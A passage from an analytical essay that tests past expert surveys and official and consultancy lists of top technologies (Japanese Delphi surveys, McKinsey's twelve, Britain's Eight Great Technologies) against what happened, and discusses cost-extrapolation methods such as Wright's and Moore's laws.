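The fifth survey, conducted in 1991, is the best of the Japanese surveys for testing a ranking, because it came just before the web spread and its thirty-year horizon has passed. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, 35 of the 43 topics that experts rated as highly important concerned a "healthy and stable life", meaning the environment, disease and natural disasters. When NISTEP later sorted that survey's top 100, it found 37 topics about life and medicine, 28 about the environment and only 10 about information technology, including two about networks.

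Five years later, the top 100 contained 24 information topics, twelve of them about networks, and only 17 about life and medicine. NISTEP attributed the change to the surge of interest in the internet. Medicine's decline was partly due to the organisers merging six topics on brain diseases into three. But the number of network topics in the top 100 had risen sixfold since 1991, which suggests that experts had underrated networks then and changed their minds once they saw the internet spreading. Gates had raised his estimate in a similar way.

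The experts of 1991 may have been right to put medicine first. A cure for cancer would have mattered enormously to Japan, and the usual measures of impact capture health badly. But several of the medical advances they wanted most did not arrive. Yokoo lists an HIV vaccine and a five-year survival rate above 70% for all cancers among the 1991 top 100 topics that were due by 2009 but still unrealised. AIDS treatment, however, progressed faster than the experts expected, with effective drug combinations arriving in 1996, ten years before their forecast date for an established treatment.

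The 1996 list can be checked more closely because NISTEP published each topic's rank and expected date. The table gives ten examples.

| Field | Topic in 1996 | Rank | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | Memory chips holding 256 gigabits | 2 | 2014 | Flash memory reached this in 2015 |
| Networks | A secure internet for phone calls and video | 8 | 2003 | Calls and video became common in the mid-2000s |
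| Networks | Widespread networks that protect privacy from hackers | 16 | 2007 | Breaches are still common |
| Networks | Pocket-size computers for multimedia communication anywhere | 66 | 2003 | Smartphones spread from about 2007 |
| Energy | Solar power plants costing under 100 yen a watt | 3 | 2012 | The world average for large plants fell to about this in 2020 |
| Energy | Large amorphous silicon solar cells with over 20% efficiency | 12 | 2011 | Not achieved, and other materials took the market |
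| Medicine | Effective prevention of the spread of cancer | 13 | 2013 | Not achieved |
| Medicine | A cure for Alzheimer's disease | 54 | 2016 | Not achieved |
| Environment | Cutting harmful exhaust from heavy trucks to a tenth | 72 | 2010 | New trucks largely met this by about 2010 |
| Disasters | Several days' warning of major earthquakes | 7 | 2023 | Not achieved |

Ten examples are too few to establish a success rate for each field, but they show that a survey can list the right technology without ranking it near the top. Experts surveyed in 1996 described something close to a smartphone, and their forecast was only about four years early. Yet they ranked it 66th, far below earthquake warnings, and ranked widespread electronic commerce 63rd, although few innovations since then have changed daily life more than these two.

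They still deserve some credit, because 66th out of 1,072 is in the top 7%. The scores near the top were also very close. The pocket computer scored 85 and the earthquake warning 92, so a slightly different panel could have reversed their order. The panel was much better at identifying a large group of promising topics than at ranking the topics within it.

Average scores for whole fields look like a worse guide to how computing compared with its rivals. Environment scored highest at 72.0, followed by electronics at 67.7 and life science at 66.1. Information (62.4) and communication (62.5) were almost exactly at the average for all fields, slightly above health (61.5) and resources and energy (60.4). An official who used these averages to divide a budget would have given the emerging internet no special priority.

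None of the top 100 topics named AI, although some of the computing advances on the list later made it possible. One lower-ranked topic was a device that could summarise books and other documents to any chosen length. It scored 60, slightly below average, and experts expected it by 2009. Chatbots made such summaries routine in the 2020s.

### Ratings that follow the news

Like the internet, the Kobe earthquake affected the scores. It killed more than 6,000 people in and around the city in January 1995, and the number of earthquake topics in the top 100 rose from four in 1991 to eight in 1996. Events can also determine which topics a survey includes. NISTEP explains that the second survey included many alternative fuels because it followed the oil crisis, and that many of them failed once oil prices settled and they looked too expensive.

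The scores of individual topics could also change quickly. NISTEP compared 382 topics that appeared in both the 1991 and 1996 surveys and found that 106 had fallen by at least ten points, while ten had risen by that much. The score for drought-resistant and salt-resistant plants fell from 92 to 61. The top 100 topics in 1996 all scored between 81 and 94, so a change of ten points could move a topic from near the top of the list to near the bottom or off it. Scores in an expert survey meant to look thirty years ahead should not change this much in five years unless experts have learned a great deal in between.

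The wording of the question can also change the ranking. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) asked which sciences and technologies Japan should focus on to address global and national challenges. Of the 120 topics it selected, 90 were about energy, resources and the environment, and 7 were about health and medical treatment. A question about global challenges naturally brings climate and energy to mind, so this result doesn't show that experts had lost faith in medicine since 1991.

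The 2024 survey divided its 836 topics among eight fields, including one whose name begins with "AI". Respondents chose which topics to rate, so each topic's score depends partly on who chose to rate it.

### Do specialists overrate their own topics?

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, the economist Gunther Tichy used the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998 to test whether the people who know most about a topic assess it best. He found that people who rated themselves top experts tended to be too optimistic, because they were personally involved and underestimated how hard it would be to make a technology work and get people to use it. The bias was stronger among experts in business than among academics.

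Austria's survey may have been especially exposed to this bias. It looked for markets that Austrian firms could dominate within 15 years, and *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (2001) explains that the survey relied on the people who were developing the technologies. This was useful because the organisers also wanted participants to coordinate their plans. But when developers say a product will succeed, they are partly stating what they intend to do.

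Tichy still thought experts' ratings of their own knowledge were an acceptable way to select them. In 1973, Firschein and colleagues had found such ratings nearly useless. Both can be right if people can tell whether they work on a topic but can't rate their knowledge accurately on a finer scale.

The Japanese tables give an idea of how large the effect on importance ratings can be, because they list separate scores for respondents who said they had high expertise in a topic. The 30 specialists in manipulating single atoms gave that technology a score of 91, compared with 71 from all 258 respondents. The specialists' score would have put it in the top 20 instead of well outside the top 100.

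That gap was large, but its direction was typical. In 47 of the other materials topics, specialists' scores averaged about 13 points higher than those of all respondents, and they were higher in 43 of the 47. Excluding topics with fewer than ten specialists lowers the average gap only to about 12 points.

The specialists may sometimes have been right, since someone who works on a material may know of uses that outsiders haven't heard of, and people may choose a field because it is important. But the specialists in nearly every topic thought their own topic more important than their colleagues did, and they can't all have been right about where their topics ranked.

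### When own-field optimism cancels out

The effect of this optimism on the ranking depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 80 people rate computing and biotechnology, which both deserve a score of 60, and everybody adds 15 points to their own field. With 40 people from each field, both technologies score 67.5, which is too high but gives the right order. With 60 computer scientists and 20 biologists, computing scores about 71 and biotechnology about 64, only because the organisers invited more computer scientists.

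Japan's system of separate panels avoids this problem, because biologists don't vote on computing. But the panels are unlikely to inflate their own fields by the same amount, so the bias probably doesn't cancel out across fields. In 1996 company employees made up 72% of the communication panel and 61% of the information panel, but only 14% of the life science panel and 7% of the health panel. If Japanese businesspeople were as optimistic as Tichy's, the scores for computing and networks were more inflated than those for medicine. That would make the average scores for information and communication look even worse as forecasts.

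The share of respondents who claimed high expertise also varied within a field, from 2% to 23% across those 47 materials topics. If specialists score a topic about 15 points higher than everyone else does, the topic with the largest share of specialists would gain about three points over the topic with the smallest share. Three points separated 55th place from 80th in the 1996 ranking.

Specialists' optimism also varied by topic. Among topics with at least ten specialists, their score ranged from 5 points below the overall score to 26 points above it. Some of this variation is noise, since ten or fifteen people is a small sample, but the variation means that subtracting a fixed amount from every specialist's score wouldn't restore the right order.

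Tichy advised using panels with a mixture of experts instead of relying on the top specialists. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) likewise recommends including well-informed people who don't work in the area. This should reduce inflated ratings, but outsiders know less about the technology, and if they all read the same newspapers, their ratings may follow the news even more closely.

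### Hoping and agreeing

Outsiders can be biased too, because anyone can want a technology to succeed. *Desirability bias* is the tendency to think an outcome is more likely because it would be welcome. *Desirability bias in foresight* (2011) examined six Delphi studies and found that participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

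This bias will lead a panel to expect too much of fields whose advances people want, such as medicine and clean energy, compared with fields few people feel strongly about, such as switching equipment. The panel will also underrate technologies whose main effects would be unwelcome.

Solar power is a possible example of hope skewing forecasts. In the survey published in 1987, experts expected large amorphous silicon cells with more than 20% efficiency by 1998. The next survey moved the date to 2004, and the 1996 survey moved it to 2011. Each forecast put the cells 11 to 15 years away. Hope may not be the only reason the date kept slipping, since researchers can honestly misjudge a hard technical problem more than once, but experts rated the cells among the most important topics throughout.

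A second survey round lets respondents see that others disagree, but it seems to do little to correct these errors in importance ratings. Yokoo and Koshiba studied the 2014 survey in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (2016) and found that respondents left 96% of their importance ratings unchanged. They changed their predicted dates more often, in 15 to 18% of cases. When a topic's median date changed, the new date was usually two or three years later, so the second round made the forecasts slightly more cautious.

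When respondents change their ratings, they mostly move towards the most common answer, which can exaggerate the differences between topics. In the first round in 1996, 70% of respondents called amorphous silicon solar cells extremely important. In the second round 82% did, which raised the score from 84 to 91. Between the rounds, from August to December, respondents had learned nothing new about the cells except how others rated them. A score of 84 would have put the cells at about 70th in the final list, but they finished 12th. For topics that most respondents had called merely "important", the same shift towards the majority could lower the score.

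The median hid signs of high-temperature superconductors, as it had with Dolly. Yokoo and Koshiba recount that at least one response to a Japanese survey suggested that these superconductors might arrive early, a few months before they were discovered in 1986. Partly for this reason, the organisers of the 2014 survey based their main analysis on first-round answers, which respondents gave before seeing one another's.

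## How have official and consultancy lists of top technologies held up?

Japan's surveys asked thousands of experts to score hundreds of topics, but governments and consultancies more often publish a short list of the technologies they think matter most. Some compilers tried to predict which technologies would change society or the economy, so their lists can be scored as impact forecasts. Others tried to identify where their own country should invest, and they might rightly leave out a technology that will transform the world if foreign companies are too far ahead to catch.

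### Thirteen inventions to watch

In July 1937 a committee advising President Franklin Roosevelt published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study of new inventions and their likely effects on society. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work. The committee singled out 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used with resultant social influences or significance", according to Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937). The committee numbered the inventions but didn't claim to rank them, and it wanted experts to start studying their effects at once.

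By a rough count, five of the 13 had very large effects over the next few decades: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, synthetic fibre and television. The committee warned that the cotton picker might displace millions of field workers in the South, and by about 1970 machines were picking nearly all American cotton. Six others mattered less, or much later: the photoelectric cell, fibres made from cellulose, prefabricated houses, car trailers, helicopters and similar aircraft, and fax machines, which most offices didn't buy until the 1980s. Petrol made from coal and crops grown in tanks of nutrients never became important in the United States.

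This is a good record, but many of the 13 were already on sale in 1937, so the committee only had to judge how far they would spread and what they would do. Its preference for inventions that were nearly ready also helps explain why it left out antibiotics, radar, the jet engine, nuclear power and the computer, each of which changed the world more than the car trailer, which it included. The committee could hardly have listed nuclear power, since scientists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, and radar was a military secret. But Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle ran a jet engine in England three months before the committee's report came out.

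### Six technologies for 2025

By the 2000s, American intelligence officials had several lists to work from. In a 2007 talk, *Turning Lists into Capabilities*, Engel, the deputy science officer of the National Intelligence Council, named five, including one from the CIA looking ahead to 2015 and one from RAND looking ahead to 2020. With that many lists, an evaluator could easily find one that turned out well and give its compilers too much credit.

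Another of the five, from the consultancy SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, was about disruptive civil technologies. In April 2008 the same firm prepared the National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), which covered the period to 2025. The council wanted technologies that could strengthen or weaken the United States. Its definition of "disruptive", which *Biogerontechnology impact in 2025* (2008) quotes, required only a "noticeable" effect on the country's geopolitical, military or economic power or its social cohesion, and the effect could be temporary. The title page lists six technologies without ranking them:

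| Technology | Result by 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Energy storage materials | Hit: battery prices fell by over 90% from 2010, and China came to make most of the world's batteries |
| The Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network) | Hit on spread, with a smaller economic effect than many expected |
| Service robotics | Partial: robot vacuum cleaners became common, but general household robots did not |
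| Biofuels and bio-based chemicals | Partial: American petrol contains about 10% ethanol, but most of it comes from maize, as it did in 2008 |
| Clean coal technologies | Miss: few coal plants anywhere capture their carbon dioxide |
| Biogerontechnology (treatments to slow ageing) | Miss: regulators have approved no drug for slowing human ageing |

Two hits out of six is a modest score, given that a technology needed only a noticeable effect to count as a hit. The list's omissions are a bigger failing. Half of it concerns energy, yet it leaves out the extraction of oil and gas from shale, which did more for American power than anything it included. The United States produced about 5 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2008 and over 13 million in 2025, mainly because of shale. Cheap shale gas also did much to cut coal's share of American electricity from nearly half to about a sixth, which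 reduced the potential impact of clean coal.

AI isn't one of the six either, although by 2025 the American government was restricting exports of AI chips to protect its lead over China.

The choice of topics may partly reflect the news. Oil cost about three-quarters more in April 2008 than a year earlier, so alternatives must have looked urgent. Japan's second survey had included many alternative fuels for a similar reason.

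### McKinsey's twelve

In May 2013, the McKinsey Global Institute, part of the consultancy McKinsey, published *Disruptive technologies*, a well-known list of 12 technologies chosen from more than 100 candidates. The researchers looked for technologies that were advancing quickly, had a wide range of uses, could affect a great deal of economic value and might upset existing businesses. They then estimated low and high values for each one's potential economic impact in 2025.

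The table gives these values in trillions of dollars a year. The two rank columns come from sorting the values, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Technology | Low | High | Rank by low | Rank by high | Position in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile internet | 3.7 | 10.8 | 2 | 1 | Over half the world's people used it |
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1 | 2 | Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots |
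| Internet of Things | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3 | 3= | Billions of devices, but less value than forecast |
| Cloud computing | 1.7 | 6.2 | 4= | 3= | Standard in business and behind most apps |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4= | 5 | Common in factories, rare in homes and on bodies |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | 0.2 | 1.9 | 7= | 6 | Driverless taxis in a small number of cities |
| Next-generation genomics | 0.7 | 1.6 | 6 | 7 | Cheap sequencing, few patients treated by gene editing |
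| Energy storage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 11= | 8= | About a quarter of new cars were electric or plug-in hybrids |
| 3D printing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7= | 8= | Useful in industry, a hobby at home |
| Advanced materials | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7= | 10= | Hidden inside other products |
| Advanced oil and gas exploration and recovery | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11= | 10= | Shale made the US the largest oil producer |
| Renewable energy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7= | 12 | Solar was the largest source of new generating capacity |

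The ranking depends on whether technologies are ordered by the high or low end of their ranges. Mobile internet comes first by high value, while the automation of knowledge work, which mostly means AI, comes first by low value. Renewable energy ties for seventh by low value but comes last by high value. The two orders still largely agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.87.

McKinsey's estimated ranges overlap in 27 of the 66 possible pairs of its twelve technologies, so either technology in those pairs could be worth more. Most of the other 39 pairs include one of the top five technologies and one of the bottom seven. The estimates therefore place computing, networks and robots above energy, biology and materials with some confidence, but the order within each group is much less certain.

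McKinsey put the combined potential of the 12 technologies at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year but warned that this estimate was "neither predictive nor comprehensive". Because it had valued only some uses of each technology, it also cautioned against treating the relative sizes as a ranking. The whole figure for advanced materials, for example, came from using nanoparticles to deliver cancer drugs. McKinsey also did not reduce any value to allow for the chance that a technology would fail. The high estimates for the individual technologies add up to about $40 trillion, more than the combined figure of $33 trillion, because the technologies overlap. For instance, someone who checks email on a phone uses both the mobile internet and the cloud.

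Later uses of the list did not always repeat the warning. Three McKinsey directors reused the 12 technologies in a 2015 book, calling them the "Disruptive Dozen". Fortune (2015) recommended the book for its insight into which developments would most affect business in coming decades, and presented the 12 as the technologies with the greatest potential to remake it. A reader of that article would have taken the list for a forecast. It is reasonable to ask whether people who relied on the order would have gone wrong, though it is unfair to call a missed value a failed prediction.

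### How McKinsey's order compares with 2025

Mobile internet and cloud computing belong near the top. About 4.7 billion people were using the internet on their own mobile devices by the end of 2024, and many of the services they used ran in the cloud.

McKinsey's most impressive choice was to rank AI so high. In 2013 the best-known example of software doing knowledge work was probably Watson, an IBM program that had won a television quiz, and ChatGPT was nine years away. But McKinsey's estimate of the dollar value in 2025 was almost certainly too high. Even the low end of its range equaled the output of about 110 million full-time workers, or more than 4% of the world economy in 2025. Gains that large should have shown up in national productivity figures, but Imas found no sign of AI there until 2026.

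The range for AI was also the narrowest among the top five. Its high value was only 29% above its low one, while the high value for autonomous vehicles was almost ten times the low one. The narrow range suggests that the estimators were sure of their assumptions, though they had little reason to be. People took up AI so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that it may still reach the estimated value, but later than forecast.

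The Internet of Things and robotics look overrated. McKinsey estimated in 2021 that the Internet of Things had created $1.6 trillion of value in 2020. That would have had to grow by two-thirds in five years to reach even McKinsey's low forecast for 2025. In robotics, $2 trillion of the $4.5 trillion high forecast came from robotic limbs and exoskeletons that help people with disabilities to move, but very few people had one in 2025.

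The clearest ranking errors are in the lower half of McKinsey's list. Its high estimate for 3D printing was twice its high estimate for renewable energy. But in 2025 the world invested about $450 billion in solar power, while the 3D-printing industry had sales of around $15 billion. Investment and sales don't measure benefits, but a gap that wide suggests the order was wrong. McKinsey also put autonomous vehicles above energy storage in both its low and high estimates. By 2025 batteries had changed the car industry far more than self-driving had, even counting the driver-assistance systems that McKinsey included with autonomous vehicles.

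Four of the five technologies discussed in earlier sections appear on McKinsey's list in some form. McKinsey put networks and AI at the top, biotechnology (as genomics) in the middle, and nanotechnology (as advanced materials) near the bottom. Networks and AI seem to have had more impact than nanoscale materials by 2025, at least if chips count as computing rather than nanotechnology. Where biotechnology belongs depends on how an evaluator values better health, which McKinsey tried to include in its estimates.

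Unusually, McKinsey also named ten of the technologies it had rejected. Five had nearly made the list: new types of nuclear fission reactor, fusion power, carbon capture, advanced water purification and quantum computing. McKinsey was right to leave these out, since none had transformed the economy by 2025. It described the other five as interesting but often hyped: private space flight, LED lighting, wireless charging, flexible displays and 3D displays. Two of these rejections now look doubtful, because LEDs make up about half of the lamps sold for homes and the private company SpaceX launches most of the world's satellites. The other eight rejections were correct, which fits the evidence from health care that experts are better at ruling out weak candidates than at picking winners.

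The most important omissions were probably in medicine. By late 2025 about one American adult in eight was taking a GLP-1 drug, a type that treats diabetes and obesity, and billions of people had received mRNA vaccines. Neither fits under "next-generation genomics" unless that heading is read to include most of biotechnology.

### Lists of what a country needs

In 1989 the US Congress ordered a regular report on "critical technologies", meaning those the country needed to develop for its long-term security and prosperity. The first official panel named 22 in 1991, including software, microelectronics, high-performance computing and networking, applied molecular biology, medical technology, aeronautics, energy technologies and several types of material.

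The headings are so broad that it is hard to name an important later technology the panel missed. A smartphone would fit under at least four of the 22. But the list would have given an official little help in choosing between computing and biotechnology, since both were on it. It would also be unfair to score the panel on social impact, because it was judging which technologies the country could not do without, and advanced alloys can be critical to an air force without changing how people live.

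A 1990 list from the US Department of Commerce is easier to score because it included sales forecasts. The department expected 12 emerging technologies to bring in $356 billion a year in the United States by 2000, including $150 billion from advanced materials, $75 billion from semiconductors and $50 billion from high-performance computing. It forecast only $15 billion for biotechnology and $5 billion each for AI and superconductors.

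The Department was right to predict that semiconductors would far outsell biotechnology and AI in 2000. It overrated superconductors, which were still used mainly in medical scanners and laboratories. Physicists had discovered high-temperature superconductors only four years before the list came out, so this may be another case of experts following the news. The most serious gap was that none of the 12 headings was for computer networks, although two in five American households were online by 2000.

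### Britain's Eight Great Technologies

The British government made a similar choice in 2012 and 2013. David Willetts, then the science minister, wanted to disprove the common view in Whitehall that governments can't "pick winners". Government scientists had listed 53 candidates, some of them very narrow. Willetts spent the summer of 2012 simplifying expert advice so a layman could follow it, and that autumn the Chancellor announced £600 million for the chosen technologies.

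Willetts (2013), in *Eight Great Technologies*, gave these headings:

1. The big data revolution and energy-efficient computing
2. Satellites and commercial applications of space
3. Robotics and autonomous systems
4. Life sciences, genomics and synthetic biology
5. Regenerative medicine
6. Agri-science
7. Advanced materials and nano-technology
8. Energy and its storage

The numbers are not ranks. To qualify, a technology had to be an important scientific advance, offer identifiable commercial opportunities and be something Britain was distinctively good at. The last requirement makes it wrong to score the list as a forecast of global impact.

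Unusually, Willetts invited his audience to come back in ten years to assess the list. *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on*, his own assessment, appeared about six months after that date. He concluded that the list was still strikingly topical and that the sceptics were wrong about the government's ability to identify key technologies. He had feared that some of his choices would come to nothing, like the personal jetpack, and was relieved that none had.

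### What counts as having named AI?

None of the eight headings mentions AI, but when Willetts summarised the reasoning behind the list in 2023, he gave the first heading as "AI and big data". This is an example of *relabelling*, which means describing an old choice in newer words that fit what happened. He then described how AI and machine learning had grown into major economic engines and how Britain had benefited.

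In 2013 Willetts wrote that the next generation of discoveries would come from finding unrecognised patterns in huge, mixed datasets, which is close to a description of machine learning. Someone who acted on this prediction by investing in data and computing would have been well placed for the AI boom.

But although the pamphlet named the right field, it was wrong about what would drive the boom. Willetts had argued that "crude computing power is not the be all and end all", and that Britain could do well through clever algorithms and unusually complete records. Ten years later he volunteered that he had probably been too optimistic about software that gets results with less energy. The volume of data and the raw power to process it had turned out to matter most.

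Because technologies get relabelled, a list's score can depend heavily on how strictly its headings are read. In 2023 the British government named five critical technologies: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Read strictly, the 2013 headings included only engineering biology, under its older name of synthetic biology. They included all five if AI is counted under big data, semiconductors under energy-efficient computing, quantum technologies under advanced materials (where the pamphlet mentioned quantum photonics), and telecommunications under satellites. An evaluator needs to choose a strict or generous reading before seeing the results and apply it to every heading.

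Later accounts can also leave out the parts of a list that have aged badly. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies*, a history of Britain's lists since 2013, gives the seventh heading as "Advanced Materials". Willetts's pamphlet had called it "advanced materials and nano-technology", and "nano-technology" is the part that has aged worst.

### Marking one's own work

Willetts knows the programme as well as anyone, but he was judging his own decision. He also had interests in several of the fields. By 2023 he chaired the UK Space Agency, sat on the board of Darktrace, a cybersecurity company that uses AI, and co-chaired a small fund that invests in synthetic biology. He disclosed all of these roles.

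Willetts's section on space shows how even honest self-assessment can go wrong. He says, as evidence of progress, that the first orbital launch from British soil took place in early 2023. The rocket failed to reach orbit, and the company that launched it filed for bankruptcy that April. An outside assessor would probably have called the launch a failure, or at best a partial success for building a launch site.

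Elsewhere he was more critical. Green Biologics, his pamphlet's example of a synthetic biology company, closed in 2019. Britain had only 85 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 200 in the United States and 240 in Sweden. The National Health Service was slow to use regenerative medicine, and the country had done better at generating green energy than at storing it. He still judged the list a success overall, partly because his test was whether the technologies remained relevant. Broad fields such as energy and medicine will always be relevant, so the list was almost certain to pass.

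A fairer test of this kind of list is whether Britain did better in the fields it chose than in comparable fields it passed over. Willetts offers some evidence about the chosen fields, such as an estimate that Britain has about half of Europe's synthetic biology start-ups. He doesn't show what happened in the fields he rejected, or what share of those start-ups Britain had in 2013.

He also cites research by Stephen Roper of Warwick Business School, who found that firms with public research grants grew 28% faster over about six years than similar firms without them. This suggests that grants help their recipients, but it doesn't show that ministers chose the right technologies, because firms in other fields might have grown just as fast with the same money.

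### How Britain's lists changed

Ministers did not keep to the eight technologies for long. Willetts left his post in 2014, and the business secretary appointed in 2015, who disliked industrial strategy, declined to extend the programme. Later governments drew up new lists using different methods. The table, based on the Royal Academy of Engineering's history, groups the main ones by field.

| Field | 2013: eight technologies | 2017: four "grand challenges" | 2021: seven "technology families" | 2023: five critical technologies |
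| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and AI | Big data and energy-efficient computing | AI and data | AI, digital and advanced computing | AI |
| Biology and medicine | Synthetic biology; regenerative medicine; agri-science | An ageing society | Bioinformatics and genomics; engineering biology | Engineering biology |
| Robotics and transport | Robotics and autonomous systems | The future of mobility | Robotics and smart machines | None |
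| Materials | Advanced materials | None | Advanced materials and manufacturing | None |
| Energy | Energy and its storage | Clean growth | Energy and environment technologies | None |
| Space | Satellites | None | None | None |
| Electronics, quantum and telecoms | None (quantum added soon after) | None | Electronics, photonics and quantum | Semiconductors; quantum; telecommunications |

The Academy points out that AI, data and digital technologies appear in all of these strategies. That is true of them as a group, but AI itself did not appear in a heading until the grand challenges, after neural-network programs had begun to beat people at tasks such as the board game Go. The British government seems to have moved AI up its lists as evidence arrived, much as Gates did with the internet.

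Officials used more elaborate methods over time. For the 2021 list they began with 300 emerging technologies, scored them on measures such as funding, patents and readiness for use, and combined them into 37 broader ones. They ranked these by British research strength and kept 25. They then ranked the top ten by business strength, with 40% of the score coming from the number of companies and the rest from investment in them. This ranking mostly shows where Britain was already strong in 2021, so it would have put a promising technology with few British companies near the bottom.

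For the 2023 list of critical technologies, officials assessed over 50 technologies against eight criteria, including national security and resilience as well as market potential. They dropped energy from the list, although the Treasury had just named green industries as one of five sectors for growth. Officials were answering a different question from the one Willetts had asked, and nobody in government had concluded that energy would matter less to people's lives than telecommunications. Changes of minister and purpose explain at least as much of the turnover in Britain's lists as changes in the technologies do.

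## Which methods could rank technologies better?

Officials and experts drew up most of these lists and surveys from their own judgment, and they rarely received feedback on their accuracy. Other forecasters extrapolate from data on costs, job advertisements or scientific papers, or collect people's judgments in a form that can be scored. Nobody has yet used these methods to produce a tested ranking of technologies by social impact, but researchers have tested several of the methods on part of the problem.

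### Extrapolating costs

Albright thought that forecasts about computing did well because computing had been getting cheaper for years. *Wright's law*, one of two formulas that describe how costs fall, goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production and relates a product's cost to how much of it people have already made. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives it as Y = aXᵇ, where X is the number of units made, Y is the average cost of a unit, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2ᵇ. If b is −0.32, that fraction is about 20%, so a device that costs $1,000 after the first 1,000 units will cost about $800 after 2,000 and $640 after 4,000.

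*Moore's law* originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Its general form is that a technology's cost, Y, falls exponentially with time: Y = Y₀e⁻ʳᵗ, where Y₀ is the initial cost, t is the number of years and r is the rate of decline. If r is 0.12, the cost halves in just under six years, however many units people make.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They fitted each formula to data up to a given year, then compared its forecasts for later years with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Their results were similar because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially, which makes the two formulas give the same forecast. A more complicated formula that combined both laws fitted past costs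 well but forecast later costs badly.

These forecasts become much less certain the further ahead they go. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) calculated how large the errors should be and tested the result on 51 products. In the simplest case, the variance of the error after τ years is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K measures how much the cost fluctuates from year to year and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is five times as large after ten years as after one.

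Extrapolating cost trends can rank two technologies correctly when current costs would not. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report that solar power cost more than ten times as much as wind power in 1980 but is now slightly cheaper on average. The cost of building solar plants had fallen by about 12% a year, compared with 3% for wind. Baumgärtner and Farmer think forecasters could have used past trends to predict the fall in renewable costs much earlier, and that the few who did got little attention.

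They expect the gap to widen. Wind turbines are still getting cheaper, but the other costs of building a wind farm are not, so they forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050. For solar they forecast $8 using Moore's law, or $12 to $15 using Wright's law and assuming slower growth in solar power. Growth has to slow, because at the current pace solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Once it slows, the two laws will give different forecasts, and nobody yet knows which will be more accurate.

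### Formulas against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested these formulas against *expert elicitation*, a structured survey in which specialists give a best estimate and a range of likely values. The study covered six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of cell that make hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). The researchers used four models based on the two laws to make forecasts from past dates, at most ten years before 2019, and compared the models' and experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

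Each forecast had a range that should have contained the actual cost nine times in ten. Actual costs fell outside the experts' ranges much more often than outside the models'. The experts were too sure of themselves, as Kahn and Wiener had been in 1967. The models' central estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers.

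The researchers acknowledge that six technologies from one industry over one decade are too few to show that formulas usually beat experts. Both methods also underestimated progress, with central estimates above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. A method whose estimates were all off by the same proportion would still rank the costs correctly, but this test scored each cost separately and did not score the ranking.

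The experts' pessimism about costs is surprising, since Tichy found that specialists tend to be too optimistic about their own topics. A possible explanation is that they underestimate both how hard it will be to make a new technology work and how much cheaper an existing one can get. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. Vatankhah Ghadim et al., in *Are we too pessimistic*, compared more than 40 studies of renewable energy and found that most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to costs already achieved.

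Extrapolation needs past data, which a new technology doesn't have. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues instead asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much they would need to be adapted for each customer. They then looked up how quickly technologies with similar traits had become cheaper. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This suggests that experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for forecasting its cost, although a wide range makes a high overlap easier to achieve.

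### Why a good cost forecast is not an impact forecast

An accurate cost forecast doesn't show how much a technology will change society. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the products whose costs Nagy and colleagues could forecast best. A cost forecast gives the price of a unit, but impact also depends on how many people use the technology, what they do with it and what they would have used instead.

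Anyone who uses Wright's law to rank technologies has to assume part of the answer, because the formula requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. An official couldn't use this forecast to judge how important space technology will become, because it already assumes rapid growth in its use.

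People may also be slow to adopt a technology that has become cheap. Quartz reported that renewable energy prices had fallen faster than experts expected, but that politics and opposition from established energy companies had kept renewables from spreading as fast as those prices would suggest.

Forecasts of performance have the same limitation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion in 1997. The forecast did not address social impact, and chess programs changed daily life far less than web browsers did.

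The cost data also leave out the technologies that are hardest to rank. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and production, so their sample could not include technologies that nobody has made, such as Drexler's assemblers. A forecaster can use these formulas to compare solar power with wind, but not to decide how seriously to take assemblers.

### Job advertisements

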